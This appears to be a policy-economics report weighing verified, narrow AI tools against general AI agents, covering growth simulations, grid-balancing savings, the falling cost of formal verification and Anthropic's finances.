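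Technology improves through research, although ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Tools make a human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, whereas an AI researcher does the work of one to twenty human researchers. A laboratory with 100 scientists could therefore do the work of at most 190 in Tool World. In Agent World, it could do the work of 10,100 if it also ran 1,000 AI researchers that each did the work of ten people.

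Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with a random combination of values.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2 per cent of the simulations, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and short of hardware. Sytsma's equation for research in Agent World has no term for the help that tools give human scientists. If it had one, an economy with few useful agents might fall back on tools and do just as well.

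### The share that tools capture

Compared with an economy without AI, the average gain in 2045 is 0.03 in Tool World and 2.68 in Agent World. Tools therefore add about 1 per cent of what agents would, well below 5 per cent. That percentage is this report's rough calculation, not a RAND result.

The average is far above the typical result, however, because in a few simulations growth explodes and Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. An economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6 per cent for twenty years would be only 1.72 times as large as the one with no AI, and tools would then capture 4 to 6 per cent of the gain.

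2045 is also the least favourable year for tools. In most simulations, Agent World's lead begins to widen only after 10 to 15 years, so people who do without agents lose much less in the earlier years. Counting all output from 2025 to 2045, discounted at Sytsma's 8 per cent rate, raises the tools' share to roughly 5 to 7 per cent for someone with little aversion to risk.

RAND's model thus puts tools either far below Dalrymple's threshold or close to it, depending on how much weight the explosive runs are given. The comparison is rough because Dalrymple's 2024 thesis measures the tools' share against the net profit of unrestricted AI, and much of GDP is not profit. The conflict with Aguirre is clearer, since all of these calculations give tools less than a tenth of the gain.

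### How the assumptions produce the gap

Sytsma calls the advantage of agents unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by human population growth and then removed that limit in Agent World. But this advantage also depends on his assumption that tools can do little.

In his equations, tools raise output only by helping researchers, who start as 0.5 per cent of the population. A tool that helps an accountant finish sooner or a factory waste less steel adds nothing directly. Sytsma cites studies in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 to 60 per cent across a range of occupations, but he uses them only to set the range for research. If tools also made every worker 14 per cent more productive by 2045, output with the same capital would rise by a further 9 per cent, and Tool World would be about 1.12 times as large as the economy with no AI. The tools' share of the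 gain would rise from 1 to more than 4 per cent on the average figures, and from about 4 to 17 per cent at median growth rates. The 17 per cent figure is probably too high, because productivity gains on the tasks studied may not extend to all work, but this one change to the model is still enough to take tools past Dalrymple's threshold.

Tool World also leaves out the verified tools that most need a proof, which are those that act by themselves. An autonomous grid controller, for example, is not "strictly assistive", but it is also nothing like an agent that can replace any worker, so it belongs in neither world. Because Sytsma's comparison changes scope and autonomy together, it cannot show how much of the gain requires both.

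Sytsma's assumptions about Agent World, on the other hand, strongly favour agents. He assumes that they are safe, never do worse than the average human worker, and can substitute perfectly for people in any job, and that the economy adapts to them without unemployment or political resistance. He points out that studies of existing AI mostly find that it complements human labour. If agents did too, growth in Agent World would probably be much lower, because the number of people would again limit it.

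In Agent World, uncertainty about how much computing one agent needs explains more of the variation between simulations than any other factor, followed by the share of GDP that society spends on hardware. Sytsma's range for the computing needed runs from about 100 petaflop-days (the work of a very powerful computer over 100 days) to 100,000. He based it on estimates of the computation a human brain performs, which may have little to do with what an artificial agent requires.

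Most of the gain also comes late and suddenly. Growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 when they make up more than 90 per cent. A country that allowed a modest number of agents would therefore gain little over one that kept to tools. The largest gains go to an economy in which AI does nearly all research, where people would also find it hardest to correct a mistake about safety.

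### What safety would have to be worth

Because Agent World is safe by assumption, Sytsma calculated how large the benefits his model leaves out of Tool World would have to be to make up for its lower output. These could include safety, stability or a fairer distribution of income. Counting output up to 2045, he found that they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the few simulations with spectacular results that produce much of the agents' advantage.

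Sytsma regards this as a fairly low bar, given that the danger might be human extinction. By this report's calculation from his figures, even the least risk-averse planner would choose tools if agents carried more than about a 10 per cent chance of destroying the whole economy at the outset. This threshold is far below the 50 per cent that Dalrymple assumed in 2024, but above his estimate by July 2026, which was less than 5 per cent.

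Tool World's other benefits would have to be worth more if the calculation continued past 2045. If the difference in growth persisted indefinitely, they would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times annual output.

Postponing agents costs less than forgoing them. In the model's median simulation, making agents able to replicate one year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, or 5 per cent for each month. Sytsma concludes that a delay of more than two years would use up the 1.2 years of GDP that a very cautious planner would pay for safety. But his method moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. An economy with no AI, growing at 1.8 per cent a year, would gain almost 20 per cent of GDP from the same shift. Subtracting that gain raises the limit on the delay from two years to about three.

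### Savings in particular industries

RAND's model barely covers the work ARIA had in mind for verified tools, so that work needs a separate estimate. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann put the benefits at hundreds of millions of pounds a year in fields such as grid balancing, supply chain management and clinical trial design. She gave the same range for all three and did not show a calculation. In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked for applications worth billions. The two figures are compatible if the billions are a total over many years, as they were in Dalrymple's thesis. At his discount rate of 5.33 per cent, savings of £300 million a year for ever are worth about £5.6 billion today.

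Grid balancing is the only use for which public accounts offer much of a check on estimates of value. Balancing means paying power stations, wind farms and others to change their output so that supply matches demand and no part of the network is overloaded. The *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, puts the cost at £3.09 billion in the year to March 2026. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) used a much higher figure, £7 billion for 2022/3, to argue that even small improvements would save a lot. At the newer cost, a controller would have to cut the bill by about a tenth to save £300 million.

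That would be difficult, because a large part of the bill comes from a shortage of power lines. pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* reports that £1.7 billion of the £2.7 billion spent in 2024–25 came from thermal constraints, which limit how much electricity a line can carry without overheating. When the wind blows hard in Scotland, the lines to the south reach their limit. NESO then pays Scottish wind farms to produce less and other generators to produce more. A better controller could use the existing lines more fully, but it could not make up for the shortage.

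NESO's own plans suggest a similar scale. According to National Sustainability News' *NESO plan set to deliver £3.2bn by 2028*, the operator expects efficiency improvements of every kind to save consumers up to £1.2 billion over two years. Some of the same savings could also come from ordinary engineering. SSEN Transmission, which owns the high-voltage network in northern Scotland, reported saving £296 million in constraint costs in 2025–26, partly by changing its network in Aberdeenshire. Ammann's "hundreds of millions" is therefore plausible for the British grid, but towards the lower end of that range.

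Estimates for the whole world are much larger. *Artificial intelligence*, an overview by the International Energy Agency, suggests that electricity companies could save up to $110 billion a year if they widely adopted existing AI applications. According to an article in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, the savings would come from operating and maintaining power plants and would reach that level by 2035. Much of this work is predicting which part will fail next. An engineer can check such a prediction before acting on it, so the tool needs no safety proof. The estimate is therefore good evidence that narrow AI is valuable, but little evidence of how valuable verified tools would be.

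Proof matters more for coordinating millions of car batteries and heat pumps, which no human dispatcher could do by hand. PSAL Oxford's ARIA-funded project, *ARIA SAGEflex*, trains many small controllers by reinforcement learning. Its researchers say the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid companies from adopting this method. They cite an estimate that flexible demand could save $270 billion worldwide on strengthening networks by 2040, or about $18 billion a year over fifteen years. That estimate covers flexible demand as a whole, and simpler methods such as cheap night-time tariffs could capture part of the savings.

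These figures are all potential savings. The IEA found in a 2026 report that the energy sector was still struggling to adopt AI tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

### Comparison with the revenue of general AI

General AI already earns a lot. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as quoted by the research firm Sacra. At that rate, Anthropic takes in £300 million (about $410 million) in a little over two days, and as much as Britain's entire balancing bill in just over three weeks. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

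Revenue and social value are different measures, though. If a grid operator pays £50 million a year for a controller that saves £300 million, the vendor's revenue is £50 million and the operator keeps the other £250 million. A programmer who pays $200 for a coding agent may gain far more than $200, or may gain nothing and cancel. Some of the grid's savings would also be losses to the generators that now receive balancing payments, so society would gain less than consumers would. Anthropic's revenue also includes payments from people who only ask a model for advice, so not all of it is for autonomous work.

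Anthropic also sells to the whole world, while the balancing bill is for one country that uses about 1 per cent of the world's electricity. Sacra's estimate for Anthropic in October and OpenAI's figure for August together give annual revenue of roughly $120 billion. About fifteen applications on the scale of £300 million a year would match 5 per cent of that, or $6 billion.

But Dalrymple's 5 per cent was a share of what unrestricted AI could eventually be worth, not of current sales. In RAND's model, at median growth rates, agents raise output in 2045 by 72 per cent. Five per cent of that gain is 3.6 per cent of output, or $3.6 trillion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. About 33 industries would each have to save as much as the IEA estimates for power plants to reach that sum. ARIA's 2024 call listed some twenty kinds of application, including railway signals, drug supply chains,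 construction schedules and water treatment. To reach the same sum, they would have to be worth an average of about $180 billion a year each worldwide. That is conceivable for supply chains, which run through most of the physical economy, but seems implausible for railway signals.

The two approaches therefore differ less than they seem to. The sectors with published figures add up to a small fraction of 5 per cent of a transformed economy. Tools could reach the threshold only if they spread through ordinary work in nearly every industry, as in the variant of RAND's model where each worker becomes 14 per cent more productive. Most of those tools would be assistants that people supervise, and few would be provably safe.

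### Where specialised systems still lead

Any such estimate assumes that specialised systems will remain a good way to do the job. General models have already overtaken them in some fields but not in others.

AlphaFold shows how large a specialized tool's lead can be. In 2020 its second version entered a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. AlphaFold compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, and its design includes rules of three-dimensional geometry. A general model that needs a protein's structure normally runs a program of this kind instead of predicting the structure itself.

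Weather forecasting looks similar. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system, learned from 39 years of past weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. Some breadth helps. Microsoft's Aurora trained on many kinds of weather and climate data before its developers adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. But Aurora still models only the atmosphere and oceans.

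In mathematics, general models quickly overtook specialised ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs that the Lean proof checker would accept. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and reached silver-medal standard together with a separate geometry program. People had to translate the problems into Lean for it, and some solutions took days. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, enough for gold. General models also overtook specialised provers on PutnamBench during 2026.

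Language models built for a single profession fared no better. The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT in 2023 on general text and its own large archive of financial documents. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 on questions that required calculations from company reports. GPT-4 answered about three quarters correctly and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori and colleagues, 2023) then reported 90.2 per cent for GPT-4, with better prompts and no additional medical training.

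Whether specialist or general models do better in these fields depends mainly on the data, scoring and skills involved, and little on how hard the work is. Proteins and weather come with large sets of measurements, the question is always the same, and predictions can be scored exactly against what is observed. Unrelated skills, such as drafting a contract, don't help. Questions about a company's accounts or a patient's symptoms are written in words, and answering them takes arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, all of which improve when a developer trains a larger general model. Mathematics was a borderline case. Exact scoring gave specialists an early lead, but choosing a promising line of proof turned out to depend on reasoning that general models were also learning.

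By this test, grid dispatch resembles weather forecasting. A controller receives thousands of measurements, has to respond within seconds and always pursues the same aim, so a specialised system should keep its advantage there. Supply chains and clinical trials are mixed. Forecasting demand for a drug, or deciding how many patients should receive each dose, is numerical work that suits a specialised system. But much of the staff time goes into work that doesn't suit one, such as negotiating with a late supplier or writing a trial protocol that doctors will follow. Customers already pay for general AI to do similar work. Fortune (2026) attributes Anthropic's growth partly to professionals who use its software to streamline tasks such as coding.

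## Whether verification costs let verified tools compete

A verified grid controller's closest rival is often the same controller without the safety proof. If a grid operator buys the unverified version to save money, general agents still lose the dispatch work, so high verification costs don't necessarily help agents. Those costs do weaken the case for waiting, which depends on tools that people can safely leave running unattended. Some buyers, such as the grid companies that PSAL Oxford describes, refuse to run AI unattended without a guarantee, so the cost of verification decides whether they buy the tool at all.

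That cost has five parts, and AI is making some of them much cheaper than others:

| Part | What AI can do | What still takes people or instruments |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Draft the equations and code | Measure the equipment and compare it with the model |
| Specification | Draft requirements and find contradictions | Decide what the requirements should be |
| Proof | Find proofs, often with no help | Very little once a checker accepts the proof |
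| Upkeep | Repair proofs after a change | Measure new equipment and review new requirements |
| Performance given up | Prove faster versions of the software | Measure well enough to run closer to physical limits |

### What proofs cost before AI

The usual benchmark for verification costs is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that seL4's makers spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, then 11 proving the code correct and nine improving their proof tools. Verification therefore took 20 person-years, ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel, and the proof ran to about 480,000 lines. At an assumed £150,000 per person-year, verification cost £3 million.

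CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into machine code, took only three person-years to build and prove correct. Fisher and colleagues think one reason is that its specification is much shorter than a kernel's. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves like the original, but nobody can briefly state everything a kernel should do. A compiler also works in stages, so CompCert's developers could prove one stage correct at a time.

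A paper by Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, describes how DARPA's HACMS programme used such components in aircraft. At the start of the programme, hired attackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Sixteen months later, the researchers gave them a version with new software, which included about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The attackers had the full source code and six weeks, but they could not break in. In the next phase, the researchers gave them complete control of the part of the on-board computer that ran the camera software. The attackers destroyed that software during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed to disrupt Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

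The HACMS researchers could leave the camera software and the Linux system under it unverified because seL4 kept both away from the flight controls. A grid controller could use a similar arrangement, in which a large neural network proposes commands and a small verified program blocks any that would overload a line. The neural network would then need no proof, but the small program would still need an accurate model of the grid.

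The HACMS proofs also covered less than the phrase "verified helicopter" suggests. The researchers proved, for instance, that the quadcopter ignores any message without the right credentials. They assumed the hardware worked and did not try to prove the aircraft would stay upright in a gust of wind.

### Proofs written by AI

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification much cheaper. He argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Within a year, AI had written proofs about widely used software on a scale that no team of experts had attempted.

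In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of code from 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can run for years and still miss an input that causes a crash. The two companies turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found, and a program called Rocq checked them.

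Verification used to require years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks. If all fifteen authors Anthropic lists had worked on it full time for six weeks, the total would be less than two person-years. This rough estimate leaves out computing costs and any earlier work on tools.

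However, comparing it with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because Claude proved much weaker properties. The proofs cover 239 test programs rather than all the code in the 123 libraries. They apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They also rule out crashes rather than wrong answers. An image-decoding library could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy its theorem, unless the test itself checks the picture. Claude also found no proof for some programs.

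A month later, Google DeepMind proved properties that matter more directly to users. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's agents verified libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents worked on the machine code of the existing library and wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing software, because engineers first have to work out what every part of it is supposed to do. AI has evidently made verifying existing software practical in at least some cases.

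Benchmarks show the same rapid progress, and its limits. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that when one large collection of problems was released, AI could produce verified Lean programs for only 27 per cent of them. By October 2026 Amazon had a much stronger system, EasyProver, although it was evaluated on different tests. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small programming problems, and 597 of 600 statements from an industrial collection. It used one of Anthropic's general models without extra training.

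Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test from programs written in Rust, a language in common commercial use. Textbook proofs can treat numbers as unlimited in size, but numbers in real programs have a fixed size and can overflow, so a proof must rule out overflow at every step. It must also rule out failures such as reading past the end of a list. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sample statements, or 53 per cent, with a half-hour limit for each.

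Whole projects are even harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects, each with several modules. In August 2026 the best agent completed 27. It failed mainly on requirements that involved many modules at once. The agents tended to work on each requirement separately instead of first proving general facts they could reuse, and they sometimes broke proofs elsewhere when they rewrote one part of a project. The Signal proofs show that AI can meet requirements of this kind when people guide the specification and several agents share the work. Without that guidance and division of work, a company that asks an agent to verify its control software may still get an incomplete proof.

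### Deciding what to prove

The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. At 500 lines a day, one reviewer would need about ten weeks to read those lines, but more than fifty years to read the 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof checker makes nearly all of this reading unnecessary. But a mistake in the 26,000 lines can make the whole proof worthless, and their reviewers must understand both cryptography and the processor.

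Verification companies now describe this review as their main problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications, models and assumptions. They have an interest in saying so, because their employer sells expert help with all three. Keles (2026), a software researcher without that interest, reaches a similar view in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. He argues that people used to trust a verified program partly because experts had spent years on it and risked their reputations, and other experts had reviewed it. Now that AI can produce proofs in bulk, a vendor could advertise a "verified" product after proving something trivial. He wants vendors to name the exact properties they have proved.

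AI can help find some bad specifications. People reviewed every definition in the Vero projects by hand, and Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that no program could satisfy a requirement or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. They cannot expose a requirement that a program can meet but that doesn't match the customer's needs, such as a rule that protects a steelworks' power supply before a hospital's.

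Software verifiers at least have a good world model. A processor's manufacturer documents what each instruction does, and every chip of the same type behaves the same way, so one model works for millions of machines. Building the model is still hard for some processors. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the x86 processors common in PCs and servers are considerably harder to model than RISC-V. Zellic, a security company, announced the first published proof about a complete Linux program on x86, and Leip writes that the company's approach combines AI with guidance from human experts.

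In 2011 researchers found 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with random programs. A few were in CompCert, a C compiler with parts that its maker had proved correct. Those bugs were in a stage without a proof and in the model of the hardware, and none were in the proved parts. This is strong evidence that proofs work, and it suggests looking for faults in the unproved parts and the hardware model when a verified system fails.

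No manufacturer supplies a comparable description of a regional power grid. The current that a line can safely carry depends on the wind, the air temperature and the condition of the cable. Demand depends on what millions of people do. Engineers have to measure all this, even if proof search improves. A model of the Scottish grid is also of little use in Texas, so a customer there has to pay for much of the work again.

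The same division affects upkeep. If a vendor changes a few hundred lines of a controller, an AI system can probably repair the proof overnight. If the operator replaces a transformer, engineers have to measure the new one and update the model before anyone can rely on a new proof. A tool for a stable network is therefore much cheaper to keep verified than one for a business that changes its equipment every month.

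### What ARIA's application teams built

ARIA's application projects were meant to show what this work costs in practice. The best-documented ones, in electricity and medicines, provide evidence about preparation rather than use.

PSAL Oxford's grid project aimed to build a graded set of test problems and a platform for training many small controllers, then connect the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper. It lists two main results from 2026. The first, GradMAP, trains large numbers of household devices to respond to the grid's needs without overloading local cables. The second uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power consumption of processors in a data centre within moments, which helps keep the grid's frequency steady. Both deal with controlling many devices at once, but neither is a deployed controller with a proof certificate.

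HASH, a start-up, leads the medicines project, SAILS. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. Ammann's team has reported no savings or failure rates for these products on its programme page so far.

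Before it could prove anything about a supply chain, SAILS had to interview dozens of specialists to learn how supply chains operate and what can go wrong. Those interviews are part of the cost of the world model and the specification, and a better theorem prover would not have shortened them.

ARIA's newer cybersecurity projects avoid much of this cost because they deal entirely with software. The eight teams are working on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. They may well show that verified software is affordable, but their results wouldn't show whether a verified supply chain is affordable too.

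### Performance given up

A proof can also make a product worse at its job. Fisher and colleagues collected comparisons between verified software and unverified alternatives:

| Verified software | Performance |
|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10% more processor time to pass a message |
| Programs compiled by CompCert | 7 to 12% slower than with a common compiler's usual optimisations |
| Quark web browser | 24% overhead |
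| FSCQ file system | 80% of the unverified system's performance |
| SHA-256 cryptographic code | Same as an old version of OpenSSL |
| RockSalt security checker | Faster than Google's unverified checker |

These penalties are modest and come mostly from the work of writing proofs. Programmers speed up software by adding shortcuts for common cases, and each shortcut needs its own proof. The verification teams stopped adding shortcuts once their software was fast enough. If AI wrote the extra proofs, they could add more. A proof can also speed up a program by showing that an error can't happen, so the program doesn't need to keep checking for it.

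Of the evidence here, the Little Bird flight test comes closest to a measurement on a physical machine. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling when the helicopter ran the HACMS software. That is encouraging, but one pilot's impression would not reveal a 2 per cent increase in fuel use, and the test used verified software rather than a neural network with a proved limit on the probability of harm. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning project would have compared certified and uncertified controllers directly.

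For physical systems, the main penalty is likely to come from uncertainty in the world model. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts, but engineers know this only to within 5 per cent. A controller with a proof has to stay at or below 950 megawatts, while an unverified one might use the full 1,000. If the line is full for 2,000 hours a year and replacing each missing megawatt-hour costs an extra £50, the margin costs

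50 MW × 2,000 hours × £50 = £5 million a year.

Better sensors that reduced the uncertainty to 2 per cent would cut this to £2 million, but a faster proof search would not reduce it. A shield, a program that overrides unsafe commands, causes a similar loss whenever it blocks a command that would have been harmless. But human operators also keep safety margins. If theirs are wider than the proof requires, a verified controller could carry more power than they do.

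### Who bears the loss

A buyer may decline to pay for verification even when it is worth its cost to society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this problem. In the model, automation gets cheaper quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. Checking the results gets cheaper much more slowly, because it takes human time and experience, and sometimes a long wait to see how things turn out. Agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

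Catalini and colleagues divide work that is cheap to automate into a "Safe Industrial Zone", where checking it is affordable, and a "Runaway Risk Zone", where checking it is too expensive. A grid controller that is proven safe would fit in the first zone. The researchers expect competition to push companies into the second, since a company that uses unchecked agents keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. They think chatbots and coding assistants spread early because users could check most answers in seconds. Users can't check longer and more important jobs that quickly.

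The economists also expect checkers to become scarcer, because junior employees learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over much of what they used to do. In *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray mentions research in which employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 16 per cent. The economists consider using one AI system to check another a poor remedy, because the two may share blind spots.

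A proof checker is an important exception to this argument. It is a small program with fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's blind spots, and it needs almost no human time. Where engineers can specify a task, the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of automation. The theory still applies to reviewing the specification and to work that nobody can specify, such as negotiating with a late supplier. General agents have their greatest advantage in work that nobody can specify, and there a company may have no verified alternative to buy.

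A hypothetical control system shows how much depends on who pays for an accident. Suppose an accident would cost £500 million, and its annual probability is 2 per cent without verification and 0.1 per cent with it. The verified system costs £5 million a year more:

| | Buyer bears the whole loss | Buyer bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss without verification | £10m | £2m |
| Expected annual loss with verification | £0.5m | £0.1m |
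| Annual saving from verification | £9.5m | £1.9m |
| Result after paying the £5m premium | £4.5m gain | £3.1m loss |

At this premium, verification is worth buying only for buyers who bear at least 53 per cent of the loss. A buyer who bears a fifth of the loss saves £3.1 million a year by refusing it and exposes other people to £7.6 million of extra expected losses.

A company could realistically bear only a fifth of an accident's cost. If it has assets of £100 million, it can't pay more than that share of a £500 million accident before it goes bankrupt, whatever share liability law assigns to it. The operator of a national grid, by contrast, has far larger resources and a regulator that watches it closely. Verified tools should therefore find customers more easily among large, closely supervised companies than among small ones that could cause equally large accidents.

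### How far falling costs can help

One could reply, based on Kleppmann's prediction, that it won't matter who bears the loss if AI makes verification cheap enough. In the example, the buyer who bears a fifth of the loss will pay for verification once the premium falls below £1.9 million, or 38 per cent of the original. If AI made proofs free but changed no other costs, the premium would fall that far only if proofs had made up more than 62 per cent of it.

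This seems achievable for software. Most of the work on seL4 went into proofs and proof tools, and a processor only has to be modelled once for all the programs that run on it. Vendors can also copy a finished proof at no cost. If a hundred water companies use the same verified firewall, each needs to pay only a trivial premium of £30,000 towards a £3 million proof.

The reply is much weaker for physical systems. In the power-line example, a 2 per cent safety margin alone costs £2 million a year, more than the £1.9 million that the second buyer is willing to pay, so even free proofs would not change that buyer's decision. Cheaper sensors might, and so might AI that learns an accurate world model from an operator's existing data, but neither has advanced as visibly as theorem proving. A vendor could also sell one controller design to many operators, but each would still need measurements of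 its own network.

The benefit of verification can change too. If the engineers overlook a common hazard, so that the verified system's true annual risk is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, verification saves only £5 million in total, and a buyer who bears the whole loss breaks even. Better AI could also make the unverified system safer. If its annual risk fell to 0.5 per cent, verification would save £2 million for the first buyer and £400,000 for the second, so the premium would have to fall by more than 90 per cent to persuade the second to buy. Cheap proofs would also make it easier for companies to accept work from general agents.

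But attackers also have access to better AI. If they raised the annual risk of an unverified system to 6 per cent, and the verified one stayed at 0.1 per cent, verification would save £29.5 million a year in total. A buyer who bore only a fifth of the loss would save £5.9 million, enough to justify the original £5 million premium even if proofs got no cheaper.

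## Whether customers or the pursuit of AGI drives the race

Cheaper proofs could win customers for verified tools, but losing those customers would slow frontier developers only if customers are why they race. The other possible motives are the prize of AGI itself, fear of a rival and competition between states. Each motive predicts something different about spending and about what verified tools could change:

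| Motive | Spending should follow | Likely effect of verified tools |
|---|---|---|
| Today's customers | Revenue | Large wherever tools replace agents |
| The prize of AGI | Progress towards AGI, even at a loss | Small |
| Fear of a rival winning | Rivals' progress | Small unless rivals slow down too |
| State rivalry | Other states' progress | Small, though tools could make an agreement cheaper |

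### Missions older than the products

Aguirre points out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to develop AGI. DeepMind's stated mission was "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Customer demand can't explain why these companies were founded, because they had no customers yet. But to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, a developer needs either revenue or investors who expect it.

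Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A profitable line of verified tools would not remove this reason for being at the frontier, because other developers would still be building powerful AI.

Anthropic's financial accounts are better evidence of its motives than its statements about itself, because companies' statements about themselves can support almost any explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Less than a year later, the company told investors that it hoped to "bring forth an age of miracles".

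### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives these figures:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2bn | $16.3bn |
| Operating loss | $2.1bn | $0.7bn |
| Cash from operations | −$1.5bn | +$3.9bn |

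The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

Anthropic's spending exceeded its revenue until early 2026. This is consistent with pursuing AGI but only weak evidence of that motive, because many start-ups lose money for years while they build up ordinary sales. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, but about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

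Anthropic's commitments for future years look more like a bet. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so the contracts it cannot cancel equal more than nine years of revenue at that rate.

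Yet growing sales to customers could justify much of this spending. If Anthropic paid the $630 billion evenly over five years, it would owe $126 billion a year. Its revenue would have to grow 2.7-fold to cover that, after growing more than thirteenfold in one year.

Similar reasoning applies to the share price. Tully reports that Anthropic is expected to be valued at $1.8 to $2 trillion. If investors eventually pay 25 times annual profit, and Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, a $2 trillion valuation requires revenue of $320 billion a year, about seven times the rate in the second quarter. That is ambitious, but only about a third of one per cent of world output, so an investor could expect it without believing that AI will replace most workers.

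Financial analysts have asked ordinary business questions about Anthropic. Tully's main concern is whether revenue will grow faster than spending on computing. PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, scored the company on governance and other matters before the filing and wanted to see a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. These questions suggest that investors care about sales, though it is unclear from them how much of the price reflects hopes for AGI.

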